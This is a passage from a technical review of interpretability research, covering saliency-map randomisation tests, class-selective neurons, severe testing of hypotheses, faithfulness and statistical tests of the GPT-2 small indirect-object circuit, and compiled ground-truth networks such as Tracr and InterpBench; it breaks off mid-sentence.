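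People recognise objects by their edges, so a map of edges usually seems to highlight something relevant. Methods that failed the randomisation tests had also performed very well on other metrics, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review.

A saliency map might still help people, and Leavitt and Morcos describe two studies that tested this. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that saliency maps did not help participants predict the behaviour of a network that answers questions about images. Alqaraawi and colleagues later found that maps only weakly improved participants' predictions for new images. Both studies were human-grounded evaluations in Doshi-Velez and Kim's sense. Unlike the randomisation tests, they assume that an explanation should help someone predict what the model will do. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that these results and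 those of the randomisation tests may have the same cause, because a map unrelated to the model can't help anyone predict it. But a map could also describe the model correctly and still be of little help.

### How much of the claim for saliency maps survives

Adebayo and colleagues did not intend their tests to judge saliency maps in general, and the plain gradient and GradCAM passed. A method that ignores the weights may still reveal something about the network's architecture, and it may have uses other than explanation. One team used Guided BackProp in a system for finding shadows in ultrasound images, and the natural test of such a system is whether it finds them.

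The tests also gave later work a standard to meet. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied them to networks that locate objects in an image. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier designed to show people how each patch of an image contributes, and reports that the classifier's maps change greatly when its weights are randomised. But according to Leavitt and Morcos, some researchers who found flaws in saliency methods designed sturdier ones, only for others to find significant flaws in those, a process the pair regard as a normal part of science.

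A saliency method can pass the randomisation tests without explaining anything. One that coloured the pixels according to a scrambled copy of the weights would pass, because its map would change whenever the weights did. Regnault's comparability test for thermometers had the opposite weakness, since instruments whose readings never changed could pass it.

Other proposed tests depend more on what the explanation is for. Sundararajan and colleagues required that two networks with identical outputs receive identical maps, and found that many methods violate this. The requirement suits someone who wants to know how the output depends on the input. A scientist studying mechanisms wants explanations to differ when two networks reach the same output by different procedures, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard of explanatory faithfulness also implies. A method that fails Sundararajan and colleagues'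 test may therefore serve that scientist better than one that passes.

Guided BackProp's failure is harder to dispute. Nobody who wants to understand, correct or audit a trained network can use a map that stays the same when the network's training is erased. Rejecting the method as an explanation of what a network has learned was therefore progress by the standards of scientists, engineers and regulators.

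### Neurons that respond to one class

Researchers had also found neurons that seemed to have a clear meaning. The best-known example is a single neuron that tracked sentiment in a network trained to predict text. Such examples don't establish that a network relies on these neurons, or that researchers can understand the network by collecting them.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether the more selective neurons in image classifiers mattered more. They gave each neuron a selectivity index:

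selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A neuron that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. The index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one.

The researchers then ablated neurons one at a time by setting their activations to zero and measured how much worse the network performed. In a small network for handwritten digits, a neuron's selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage from removing it, with a rank correlation of 0.095 on a scale from −1 to 1. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended to matter less. Most of this relationship came from the early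 layers. In a larger network trained on ImageNet photographs, removing highly selective neurons did no more harm than removing others.

Other ablation studies gave conflicting results. Amjad and colleagues confirmed the finding for single neurons, but when they removed neurons in groups, selectivity appeared beneficial. Zhou and colleagues found that removing a selective neuron could lower accuracy on particular classes and raise it on others, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. One explanation is redundancy. If five neurons all detect cats, removing any one may change little, even though the network depends on the group.

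Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, saw a further limit to ablation. It disables a neuron in a network that learned to work with that neuron, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn selective neurons in the first place. They therefore changed the training itself. A network learns by reducing a quantity called the loss, which normally measures its errors. They used

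loss = error − α × (average selectivity)

Training rewards selectivity when α is positive and penalizes it through a higher loss when α is negative, so that the network learns to avoid it. If selective neurons were necessary, accuracy should have fallen when training discouraged them.

| Network and images | Average selectivity | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
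| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Cut by a factor of about 2.5 | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Cut by a factor of about 20 | Fell by about 2 points |
| VGG16-like network, CIFAR-10 | Cut by a factor of 10 | Fell by about 1 point |

Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy immediately, and under a strong reward ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25 per cent.

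The penalty could have merely spread the same selectivity across many neurons, so that no single neuron looked selective but a weighted combination of them did. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that their selectivity fell as well, so the penalty had reduced selectivity in general rather than just redistributing it. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the selectivity of these combinations hardly changed.

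Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, later narrowed the conclusion in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023). They trained a larger network on ImageNet and varied when the penalty began. A strong penalty on the early and intermediate layers impaired learning if it was applied from the start, but did little harm if it began after the first epoch (one complete pass through the training images). In the last block of layers, selective neurons remained more important than randomly chosen ones throughout training. The image classifiers in these studies therefore depend on selective neurons at some layers and stages of training, but not at every one.

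These experiments mostly measure importance by accuracy on ordinary test images. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) summarises a follow-up in which Leavitt and Morcos used other measures. Reducing selectivity made networks more robust to natural changes in the images, while increasing it could make them more robust to deliberate attacks. Engineers could therefore draw opposite conclusions about selectivity, depending on which kind of robustness they need. Morcos and colleagues cautioned that they had measured selectivity for whole classes, and that neurons selective for simpler features, such as curves, might behave differently.

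### From a vague claim to a strong hypothesis

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos advise researchers to draw hypotheses from intuition and then test them. They also recommend measuring effects instead of inspecting pictures, being most sceptical of the explanations that feel most satisfying, and running experiments with people whenever an explanation is meant for people. To show what a good hypothesis looks like, they start with a vague claim about feature-selective neurons and improve it in three steps.

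| Strength | The claim, paraphrased | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Networks are founded on feature-selective neurons. | Nothing that a test could contradict |
| Weak | If feature selectivity matters, researchers will find selective neurons. | A prediction |
| Average | If a network needs selective neurons for its best accuracy, ablating them will make it less accurate. | A causal intervention |
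| Strong | If it needs individual curve neurons, ablating one will reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to the neuron's selectivity. If it relies more on patterns across neurons, removing the pattern for curves will do greater damage. | A rival hypothesis and a quantity to compare |

The weak version can fail, but passing it means little, because some neurons will respond to curves by chance and the hypothesis sets no threshold for how many would be surprising. The average version replaces "matters" with a definite effect on accuracy, but a drop in accuracy might show only that damaging a network makes it worse. The strong version addresses this by predicting where accuracy should drop and by how much.

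Suppose a network classifies 90 per cent of round objects correctly. Ablating the neuron most selective for curves reduces this to 88 per cent, and ablating a less selective one reduces it to 89. Removing the pattern for curves across all neurons reduces it to 75. In that case, the network relies more on the distributed pattern than on either neuron. An experimenter would also remove a random pattern of the same size, in case any intervention on that scale would lower accuracy by 15 points.

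Leavitt and Morcos's criticism of ablation applies even to the strong version. Both of its experiments intervene on a trained network, so neither shows whether the network had to learn curve detectors. Testing that requires changing how the network is trained, as they did in their selectivity experiment.

Following these steps also means choosing a purpose without discussing it. The first claim is about what networks are founded on, and the third is about accuracy on a test set. Replacing the first with the third makes the claim testable, but no experiment on the network can show that accuracy was the right thing to care about.

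### Whether the method would have revealed an absence

A falsifiable hypothesis may still face a test that it was almost certain to pass. "The network recognises this bird by its outline" could be false, but anyone who checked it with Guided BackProp would see an outline either way. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, therefore recommend severe testing, an idea from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A test is severe if a false hypothesis would probably fail it. For researchers, this means asking how likely their method is to reveal that a mechanism is absent.

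At the invented bank, the team could train 100 comparison models on applications from which they had deleted every sign of an employment gap. If their search procedure still reports an employment-gap circuit in 90 of these models, then finding one in the real loan model is poor evidence that the circuit exists. If it reports a circuit in only 2, the same finding is much stronger evidence. The team could measure this false-positive rate before looking at the real model, because it is a property of the search procedure.

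Vilas and colleagues draw several practical rules from this idea. A hypothesis should predict something different from what an untrained model would show. Researchers should check whether another plausible mechanism would produce the same observations, and they should try their methods on systems whose design they already know. Later researchers have applied formal hypothesis tests to circuits and random controls to sparse autoencoders.

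A test's severity depends on the alternative it can rule out. A network with random weights is easy to rule out, because almost any sign of learning distinguishes it from a trained network. A second trained network that reaches the same answers by another route is much harder to rule out. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. Researchers find a neuron that causes the masculine form. If every doctor in the training data is male and every male is a doctor, the neuron might represent the profession, which would suggest a bias, or the gender. Both readings fit all the data, and comparison with a random network would rule out neither. The researchers need sentences about female doctors or men in other jobs, for which the two readings predict different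 activations.

### A rating of four kinds of method

Lee and colleagues' paper, which appeared in May 2026, argues that researchers could use interpretability to evaluate models if its claims met three scientific standards. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if the method finds the same mechanism across runs and under small changes, and predictive if it leads to correct expectations about new conditions. The paper rates four families of method against these standards:

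| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models first predict concepts that experts have labelled, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray, and then use only those concepts to reach an answer. An expert can correct a concept and see whether the answer changes. Attention-based explanations use the weights with which a language model combines information from different words.

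No family meets all three standards. The ratings are the authors' own judgement, since the main text describes no scoring procedure that another group could repeat. They also apply to whole families of methods, although the paper defines falsifiability as a property of claims. A researcher using a probe can claim that a model "understands" employment gaps, or that the probe will correctly classify 95 per cent of applications from another country. The second claim is far easier to refute, even though both rely on the same method. The table is therefore more useful as a summary of where one group of researchers sees weaknesses than as a baseline for measuring improvement.

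### True findings that do not matter

Falsifiability also doesn't make a hypothesis important, and better scoring wouldn't change that. Suppose a researcher at the bank hypothesizes that one neuron in the loan model responds to semicolons. She predicts that ablating it will change one recommendation in a thousand among applications with semicolons and none among the rest, and notes that a rival account based on sentence length predicts a different pattern. She runs the experiment on new applications, with random controls, and every prediction holds. Her hypothesis meets the demands of the strongest version in Leavitt and Morcos's example and has survived a severe test, but it is of almost no interest to the scientist, the engineer or the regulator.

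Suppose a colleague finds moderate evidence that the model infers maternity leave from employment dates. His test is less severe and his result less certain, but the regulator would rather have his finding than a hundred like the first. Falsifiability can't explain her preference, because it concerns how well evidence supports a claim, not how much the claim is worth knowing. If the field measured progress by counting hypotheses that had survived severe tests, researchers could raise the count by testing unimportant claims about punctuation.

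Leavitt and Morcos partly anticipate this objection. They say that strong hypotheses should concern the causes of a network's function, and that merely proving that something exists rarely reveals much. This standard excludes many trivial findings, but not the semicolon neuron, which affects what the model recommends. To dismiss the neuron as unimportant, a reader has to say how large an effect must be, or which recommendations matter most, and that depends on what she wants from the model. A scientist might also value the neuron later, if the same mechanism turned out to explain how the model handles many other features of a text.

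## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Researchers have examined the indirect-object circuit more closely than any other circuit in a language model, and its discoverers published it with numerical criteria that it could fail. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, finishes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object of the verb. A simple way to find it is to list the names, discard any that occurs twice and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claimed that a circuit of 26 components implements this procedure. To their knowledge, this was the largest attempt at an end-to-end explanation of a natural behaviour in a language model.

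A language model gives every possible next word a raw score, its logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The team measured performance by comparing two of them:

logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

A positive score means that the model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. The average was 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, which the team generated from 15 sentence templates. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John" (e^3.56 ≈ 35). The score was positive on 99.3 per cent of the prompts. However, it compares only the two names, and the model gave the right name an average probability of only 49 per cent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which counts each completion as right or wrong, reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent for GPT-2 small.

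### Tracing the circuit backwards

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. An attention head moves information from earlier words to a later position in the text, and its attention weights determine how much it takes from each word. The researchers searched for the important heads with a technique they called path patching. They ran the model on an ordinary prompt, but along one route they replaced a head's activations with those it had produced on a matching prompt with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". The second prompt has the same grammar, but no single name is the right answer. If the replacement lowered the logit difference, the route carried information about which name to output.

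The team started at the output and worked backwards. Three heads in the later layers had a large direct effect on the logits, and they attended mostly to the correct name, with an average weight of 0.59. The team then calculated what these heads would output if they attended only to a given name. That name was among the five most likely next words more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The team called these three heads name movers. It then patched the paths into them and found four heads that reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name. Those four depend on heads that detect the repetition.

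| Type of head | Role in the circuit |
|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | Detect that a name has occurred before |
| Previous-token | Copy information about each word to the position after it |
| Induction | Use that copied information to detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition (4 heads) | Turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name |
| Name mover (3) | Copy the remaining name to the output |
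| Backup name mover (8) | Copy the name if the name movers stop working |
| Negative name mover (2) | Lower the score of the right name |

The heads that detect the repetition might pass on which name occurred twice, or where it first appeared. To find out, the researchers replaced these heads' output with output from sentences with different position information. The drop in logit difference was at least 88 per cent as large as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they changed the repeated name but kept its position, the drop was less than 8 per cent as large. These heads therefore mostly pass on position. The experiment tested two rival accounts against each other, as Leavitt and Morcos had recommended.

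The team disabled all three name movers at once to check for others it had missed. To its surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because backup heads that had previously done little copying took over.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues ablated every attention head outside it. They replaced each head's activation with its average over three-name prompts from the same template, a method known as mean ablation. This removes the information about which name is right but keeps the information about grammar. Let M be the full model, C the circuit and F the average logit difference. The simplest criterion is faithfulness, which requires a small value of

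|F(M) − F(C)|

The team measured a gap of 0.46 between the circuit's performance and the full model's, which was 3.56. The gap is 13 per cent of the model's performance, so the circuit recovered 87 per cent.

A faithful circuit may still omit a second mechanism that does the same work. The completeness criterion therefore removes a set of components K from both the circuit and the model and compares what remains. For every possible K inside the circuit, the following gap should be small:

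|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Suppose that removing the name movers lowers the circuit's score to 1 but the model's only to 3. The gap of 2 means that the model has other components that can copy the name. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many for the researchers to check them all. The gaps were small when they chose K at random or removed one type of head at a time. But when they built K step by step to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original score. The circuit therefore failed the hardest version of the test.

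Minimality requires every component v to matter. For each v, there should be some set K for which this difference is large:

|F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)|

Every component changed the score by at least 1 per cent of the model's original logit difference. The set K matters particularly for the backup heads, which have a visible effect only after the name movers are removed.

Faithfulness alone was not enough to evaluate the circuit. Wang and colleagues also assembled a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads, and its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, at least as good as the larger circuit's. Random removals showed that the simpler circuit was less complete, although the step-by-step search found similarly large completeness gaps in both.

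All three criteria serve the scientist's aim of describing the model correctly, but they apply only to the part of the model the researchers examined. GPT-2 small also contains MLP layers, which process each position separately, and the researchers left these running throughout. Disabling all the MLP layers after the first made the model unable to do the task. The circuit explains how attention heads route the names, but not what the MLP layers contribute.

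### How the score changes with the ablation

The 87 per cent figure depends on how the team measured it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, list six choices that researchers make when they ablate parts of a transformer such as GPT-2. Seven earlier papers had each used a different combination. Miller and colleagues varied several of these choices, along with the prompts and the averaging, without changing the circuit.

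| Change to the measurement | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components instead of whole components | Much higher |
| Substitute activations from another prompt instead of an average | Lower, though not significantly so for connections |
| Ablate at every word position, including those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Use only prompts in which the repeated name comes first | Higher |
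| Calculate the average from more three-name prompts | Higher |
| Work out a percentage for each prompt before averaging | Much higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100 per cent, which means the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. This happened when the researchers ablated connections at specific word positions, the combination they thought best represented the original hypothesis.

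The order of averaging can change the score, as an invented example shows. Suppose the model's logit difference is 5 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 4 and 2. Averaging the logit differences first gives 3 for both, so the circuit recovers 100 per cent. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 80 and 200, which average 140. Wang and colleagues used the first method, which gave them the lower figure. Miller and colleagues also found prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of per cent, as can happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and the published explanation doesn't account for this variation.

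Some of the disagreement arises because researchers who use different ablations are answering different questions. Setting an activation to zero removes everything a component contributes, including the information that the next word should be a name. Mean ablation preserves that information, because it is the same in all the prompts. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zero ablation to anyone who wants the circuit to include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation to anyone interested only in which name the model chooses. They found the same dependence in a tiny network whose exact program they knew. One connection there carried only the positions of words, and whether it belonged to the correct circuit depended on the ablation. A faithfulness score therefore depends on the question as well as the circuit, so two teams can compare their scores only if they asked the same question.

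The choice of ablation can even reverse a conclusion. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that zero ablation and substitution from other inputs gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that some variation remains when the ablation is fixed. In GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, it found that a component's importance differs from prompt to prompt even when researchers compute it exactly, so a search over another sample of prompts can select another circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) proposes a search method whose circuits are at least as stable across samples as those from a standard method, and in most cases more stable.

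### Statistical tests of published circuits

Wang and colleagues' criteria left open how small a gap had to be. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into statistical tests with fixed thresholds. They tested for three properties:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half of the prompts. The researchers accepted anything between 40 and 60 per cent.
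- **Independence.** After researchers knock out the circuit, the scores of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection from the circuit should change its score more than removing a useless one. For comparison, the researchers added random connections to the circuit and measured the effect of taking them out again.

They applied the tests to two circuits that programmers had built into small networks and to four that researchers had discovered in trained ones.

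| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continues a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (predicts a variable name in code documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Greater-than (completes a date with a later year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two discovered circuits that passed any test came from toy models, while the greater-than and indirect-object circuits both came from GPT-2 small. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the indirect-object circuit's connections without much effect on its faithfulness. This is compatible with the original minimality result, because a redundant part can pass the original test and fail the later one. Wang and colleagues tested whether each head matters after some other set of heads is removed,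 while Shi and colleagues removed single connections from an intact circuit.

The circuit did much better when Shi and colleagues compared it with random circuits rather than with an ideal. It was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections. Knocking it out also did more damage than knocking out a random circuit of the same size. But with one kind of ablation, knocking out the circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model, so the researchers warned against relying on knockout damage alone.

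For equivalence and independence, a pass means only that the test found no violation. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests would miss one, which weakens the passes more than the failures. The indirect-object circuit is therefore far from an arbitrary selection of components, but part of the task is performed outside it, and some of its connections are unnecessary.

### Several explanations that pass the same test

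Many different circuits could pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several procedures compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is true but not both. Another checks whether the first input is true and the second false, or the reverse.

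The researchers imitated the two main ways of finding a mechanistic explanation. In one, they listed the parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logical operation. They found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy, averaging about 536 consistent readings each. In the other, they started from two candidate procedures and searched for places in the network that behaved like the steps of each. To test a match, they altered a step in the procedure and the corresponding activations in the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure. The network had more than 45,000 explanations that met the field's criteria, and most of them contradicted one another.

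The median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the count, but only up to four operations. Preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that networks this small may be unlike language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the same problem in large networks. These have so many possible subsets of connections that some with little overlap will add up to nearly the same output. The proof assumes that the network behaves approximately linearly in the relevant region.

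Experiments on language models have found that searches return different circuits, but the results differ on whether those circuits function alike. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that changing the inputs to Pythia models (a family of open language models) with up to 1.4 billion parameters produced circuits with different parts that were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied defensible choices of method in GPT-2 small and found that the circuits' functions were almost unrelated, with an agreement score of 0.0146, where 0 means chance. Those circuits still resembled one another more than random circuits of the same size did, with an instability of 0.2746 compared with 0.4230 for the random circuits. Both results may be correct because the papers varied different things.

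Méloux and colleagues set out a pragmatic reply to their own result. On this view, an explanation need not be unique if it helps people predict and control a system. For example, physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

The indirect-object circuit has some predictive value. If GPT-2 small relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating the right name as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day". The model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the inserted sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause. The researchers conceded that somebody could have found these prompts without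 knowing the circuit.

However, the comparison with physics covers only part of the problem, because two circuits that agree on the tested prompts may differ on others, while the two formulations of mechanics agree on every prediction. Control is even harder than prediction, since disabling one mechanism will not stop a behaviour that another can also produce, as the team discovered when it disabled the name movers. The pragmatic reply therefore works for a stated range of predictions and interventions, which researchers have to test.

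### Other prompts and other models

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the circuit on two kinds of altered prompt that the published procedure should not be able to solve. The full model's performance dropped, but the circuit running alone kept working and clearly outperformed the full model. Most of its heads behaved almost exactly as they had on the original prompts. This result supports the list of heads more than the description of what they do, because the same heads solved prompts that the three-step procedure cannot. It also counts against the circuit's faithfulness on those prompts, since the circuit did not reproduce the model's errors.

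Averaging over many prompts can also hide differences between them. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. These circuits overlapped strongly with those from patching methods, which is a form of convergent validity. But they fell into distinct groups by prompt format. The groups depended mainly on the order of the names in GPT-2 small, and on smaller changes in wording in Pythia-160M. Heads received different signals in different groups, which Franco and colleagues interpret as different mechanisms for finding the right name. The single circuit in the original paper seems to combine several of these mechanisms.

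*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that shared one training recipe and differed only in their random starting point. The researchers transplanted the activations of a set of heads from one prompt into another and counted how often the model then gave the answer that belonged to the first prompt. They tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads to find the smallest set that exceeded a fixed success rate. All six models were between 98.9 and 99.8 per cent accurate, but GPT-2 small needed three heads and the others two. At a stricter success rate of 95 per cent, some of the five needed two heads and others three. The number of heads needed in one model went from two to three and back during the second half of its training.

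These small sets don't replace the 26 heads, because the heads that carry the answer presumably depend on others to compute it. The sets show that equally accurate models can differ inside, so a circuit found in one model is only a hypothesis about another. Models with different designs differ more. According to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a 370-million-parameter Mamba model, which is not a transformer, solves the task by shifting names one position forward and performing the key operations in its 39th layer.

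### An audit of causal claims

If so much depends on the method, researchers could at least state their assumptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, May 2026) examines whether they do. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for an experiment to establish a causal claim. A patching experiment, for instance, supports a claim about one pathway only if the patch has not activated a different one. Lin and Liu argue that papers often report a validation score, such as faithfulness, as if it settled the causal question.

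Lin and Liu selected ten papers, and one coder assessed each. None had a section dedicated to identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without separating the two, three did so with caveats, and two separated them. They say that a small, hand-picked sample can't show how common the pattern is.

Lin and Liu used two coders for a larger audit of 30 papers. They found that 19 papers substituted a validation score for assumptions under a strict rule for resolving the coders' disagreements, and 26 did under a permissive rule. The coders agreed 57 per cent of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When another coder repeated that part of the work, kappa against the earlier verdicts was only 0.08. Lin and Liu acknowledge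 that the exact counts are sensitive to coding choices, but they regard as robust the finding that none of the 30 papers had a section dedicated to its assumptions.

That finding is weaker than it looks because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract has no room for such a section. They would probably have reported zero even if every paper had contained one, so the test was not severe in Mayo's sense. The audit of ten papers supports the claim better because it used evidence from the main texts.

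Lin and Liu propose a disclosure rule for any paper that uses causal language. Its abstract should state whether the claim is causal and name the strategy that supports it. The main text should list the assumptions. For each one, it should give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumption failed. For the indirect-object paper, they list three assumptions: that the circuit includes every pathway for the task, that patching doesn't activate parallel circuits, and that the logit difference captures what matters about the behaviour.

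The audit seems too harsh in recording no falsifiability test in Wang and colleagues' paper. Their completeness criterion tests whether the circuit leaves out other pathways, and they reported that the circuit failed the hardest version of this test. Still, readers could have seen what that failure meant for the main claim if the paper had listed its assumptions at the start. Such a list would also have made the ablation method part of the claim, the change that Miller and colleagues' results most clearly require.

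### The wording that survives

Wang and colleagues described their result as an explanation of how GPT-2 small performs the task, but noted gaps in it. The result no longer justifies concluding that the model uses one procedure, that the 26 heads contain all of it, or that other models work in the same way. The evidence supports the narrower claim that, on prompts from 15 templates, 26 attention heads recover about 87 per cent of GPT-2 small's average preference for the right name when researchers replace the other heads' activations with averages from three-name prompts. It also supports the main roles assigned to the heads, such as copying a name or turning attention away from a repeated one, at least on prompts like those from the templates.

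The narrower claim is that a sufficient circuit exists, and researchers can establish such claims. He and colleagues registered 223 claims about circuits and a refusal mechanism in models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, along with the resources they expected each test to require, and experiments confirmed 220. For a scientist, finding the indirect-object circuit was still progress, because it revealed working parts of a language model that nobody had described before. It would not satisfy a regulator who had to rule out every other route to the same output, since the model can still name the right person after its three name movers stop working.

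## Test networks with known answers and a shared benchmark

Researchers cannot check the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit against the procedure GPT-2 small really uses, because nobody knows that procedure independently. They can avoid this problem by building a network whose procedure they choose. This gives them ground truth, a correct answer known independently of the method under test.

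### Compiling a program into a network

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) presented *Tracr*, a compiler that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer without training. The programmer writes in RASP, a language whose instructions roughly correspond to the parts of a transformer. Some instructions change the value at each position in the text separately, as an MLP layer does. Others select which positions to read and average the values there, as an attention head does.

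Their main example calculates the fraction of letters so far that are "x". The program first creates a variable, is_x, which is 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere. At each position, it then averages is_x over that position and all earlier ones. For the input "xacx", the calculation goes as follows.

| Letter | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions averaged | 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 4 |
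| Output | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiler represents the program as a graph of operations and works out which values each variable can take. It turns the step that creates is_x into an MLP layer and the averaging step into an attention head. It then assigns these parts to layers in the right order, gives each variable its own dimensions in the activations, and writes out the weights. The network has 14 numbers at each position, of which 12 hold the input, one holds is_x and one holds the output. Attention and MLP layers have to alternate, starting with attention, so the network also contains one layer of each kind that does nothing. A method for finding circuits should pick out only the two working parts.

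Compiled networks are much simpler than trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two variables share a dimension. Trained networks are thought to rely on superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. A method may therefore succeed on a compiled network because the variables are already separate. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to read the source program directly from compiled weights. It reproduced more than 30 per cent of the test programs exactly, and more than 70 per cent of its programs did the same thing as the original. They attribute this to the simple form of the weights, which trained networks lack.

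Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by compressing the activations into fewer dimensions. The letter-counting network worked just as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A network that sorted numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but the average similarity between its layers and the original's was only about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The original network had a separate slot for each position a number could take in the sorted list, while the compressed one seemed to store the position as a single value. It had learned a different way to do the task, so the original program no longer described exactly how it worked.

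Lindner and colleagues therefore advise researchers to treat success on compiled networks as a minimum bar for a method, and not as full validation.

### Training a network to follow a known circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to make a more natural network that still has a known circuit. They assign each part of the circuit to a component of an untrained transformer. They then train the transformer by ordinary gradient descent, penalising it both for wrong answers and for departing from the circuit.

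The main technique is the interchange intervention, which replaces a component's activations with those from another input, as in the patching experiments on GPT-2 small. Suppose the letter-counting program runs on "xacx" but uses the is_x values from "axxa", which are 0, 1, 1 and 0. Its output changes from 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. If the researchers make the same swap in the component assigned to is_x, the transformer's output should change in the same way. Earlier researchers had trained networks with a penalty for not producing the matching output after such a swap.

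That penalty leaves a loophole, because it never touches the components without an assigned role. Suppose a network has to compute 3x + 2, and one component is supposed to do all the work. One spare component could add x to the result while another subtracted it. Every answer would be right, and every swap in the assigned component would have the right effect, but the spare components would still be taking part. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a strictness penalty. They swap the activations of a spare component and penalise the network if its answer changes. The full training loss is

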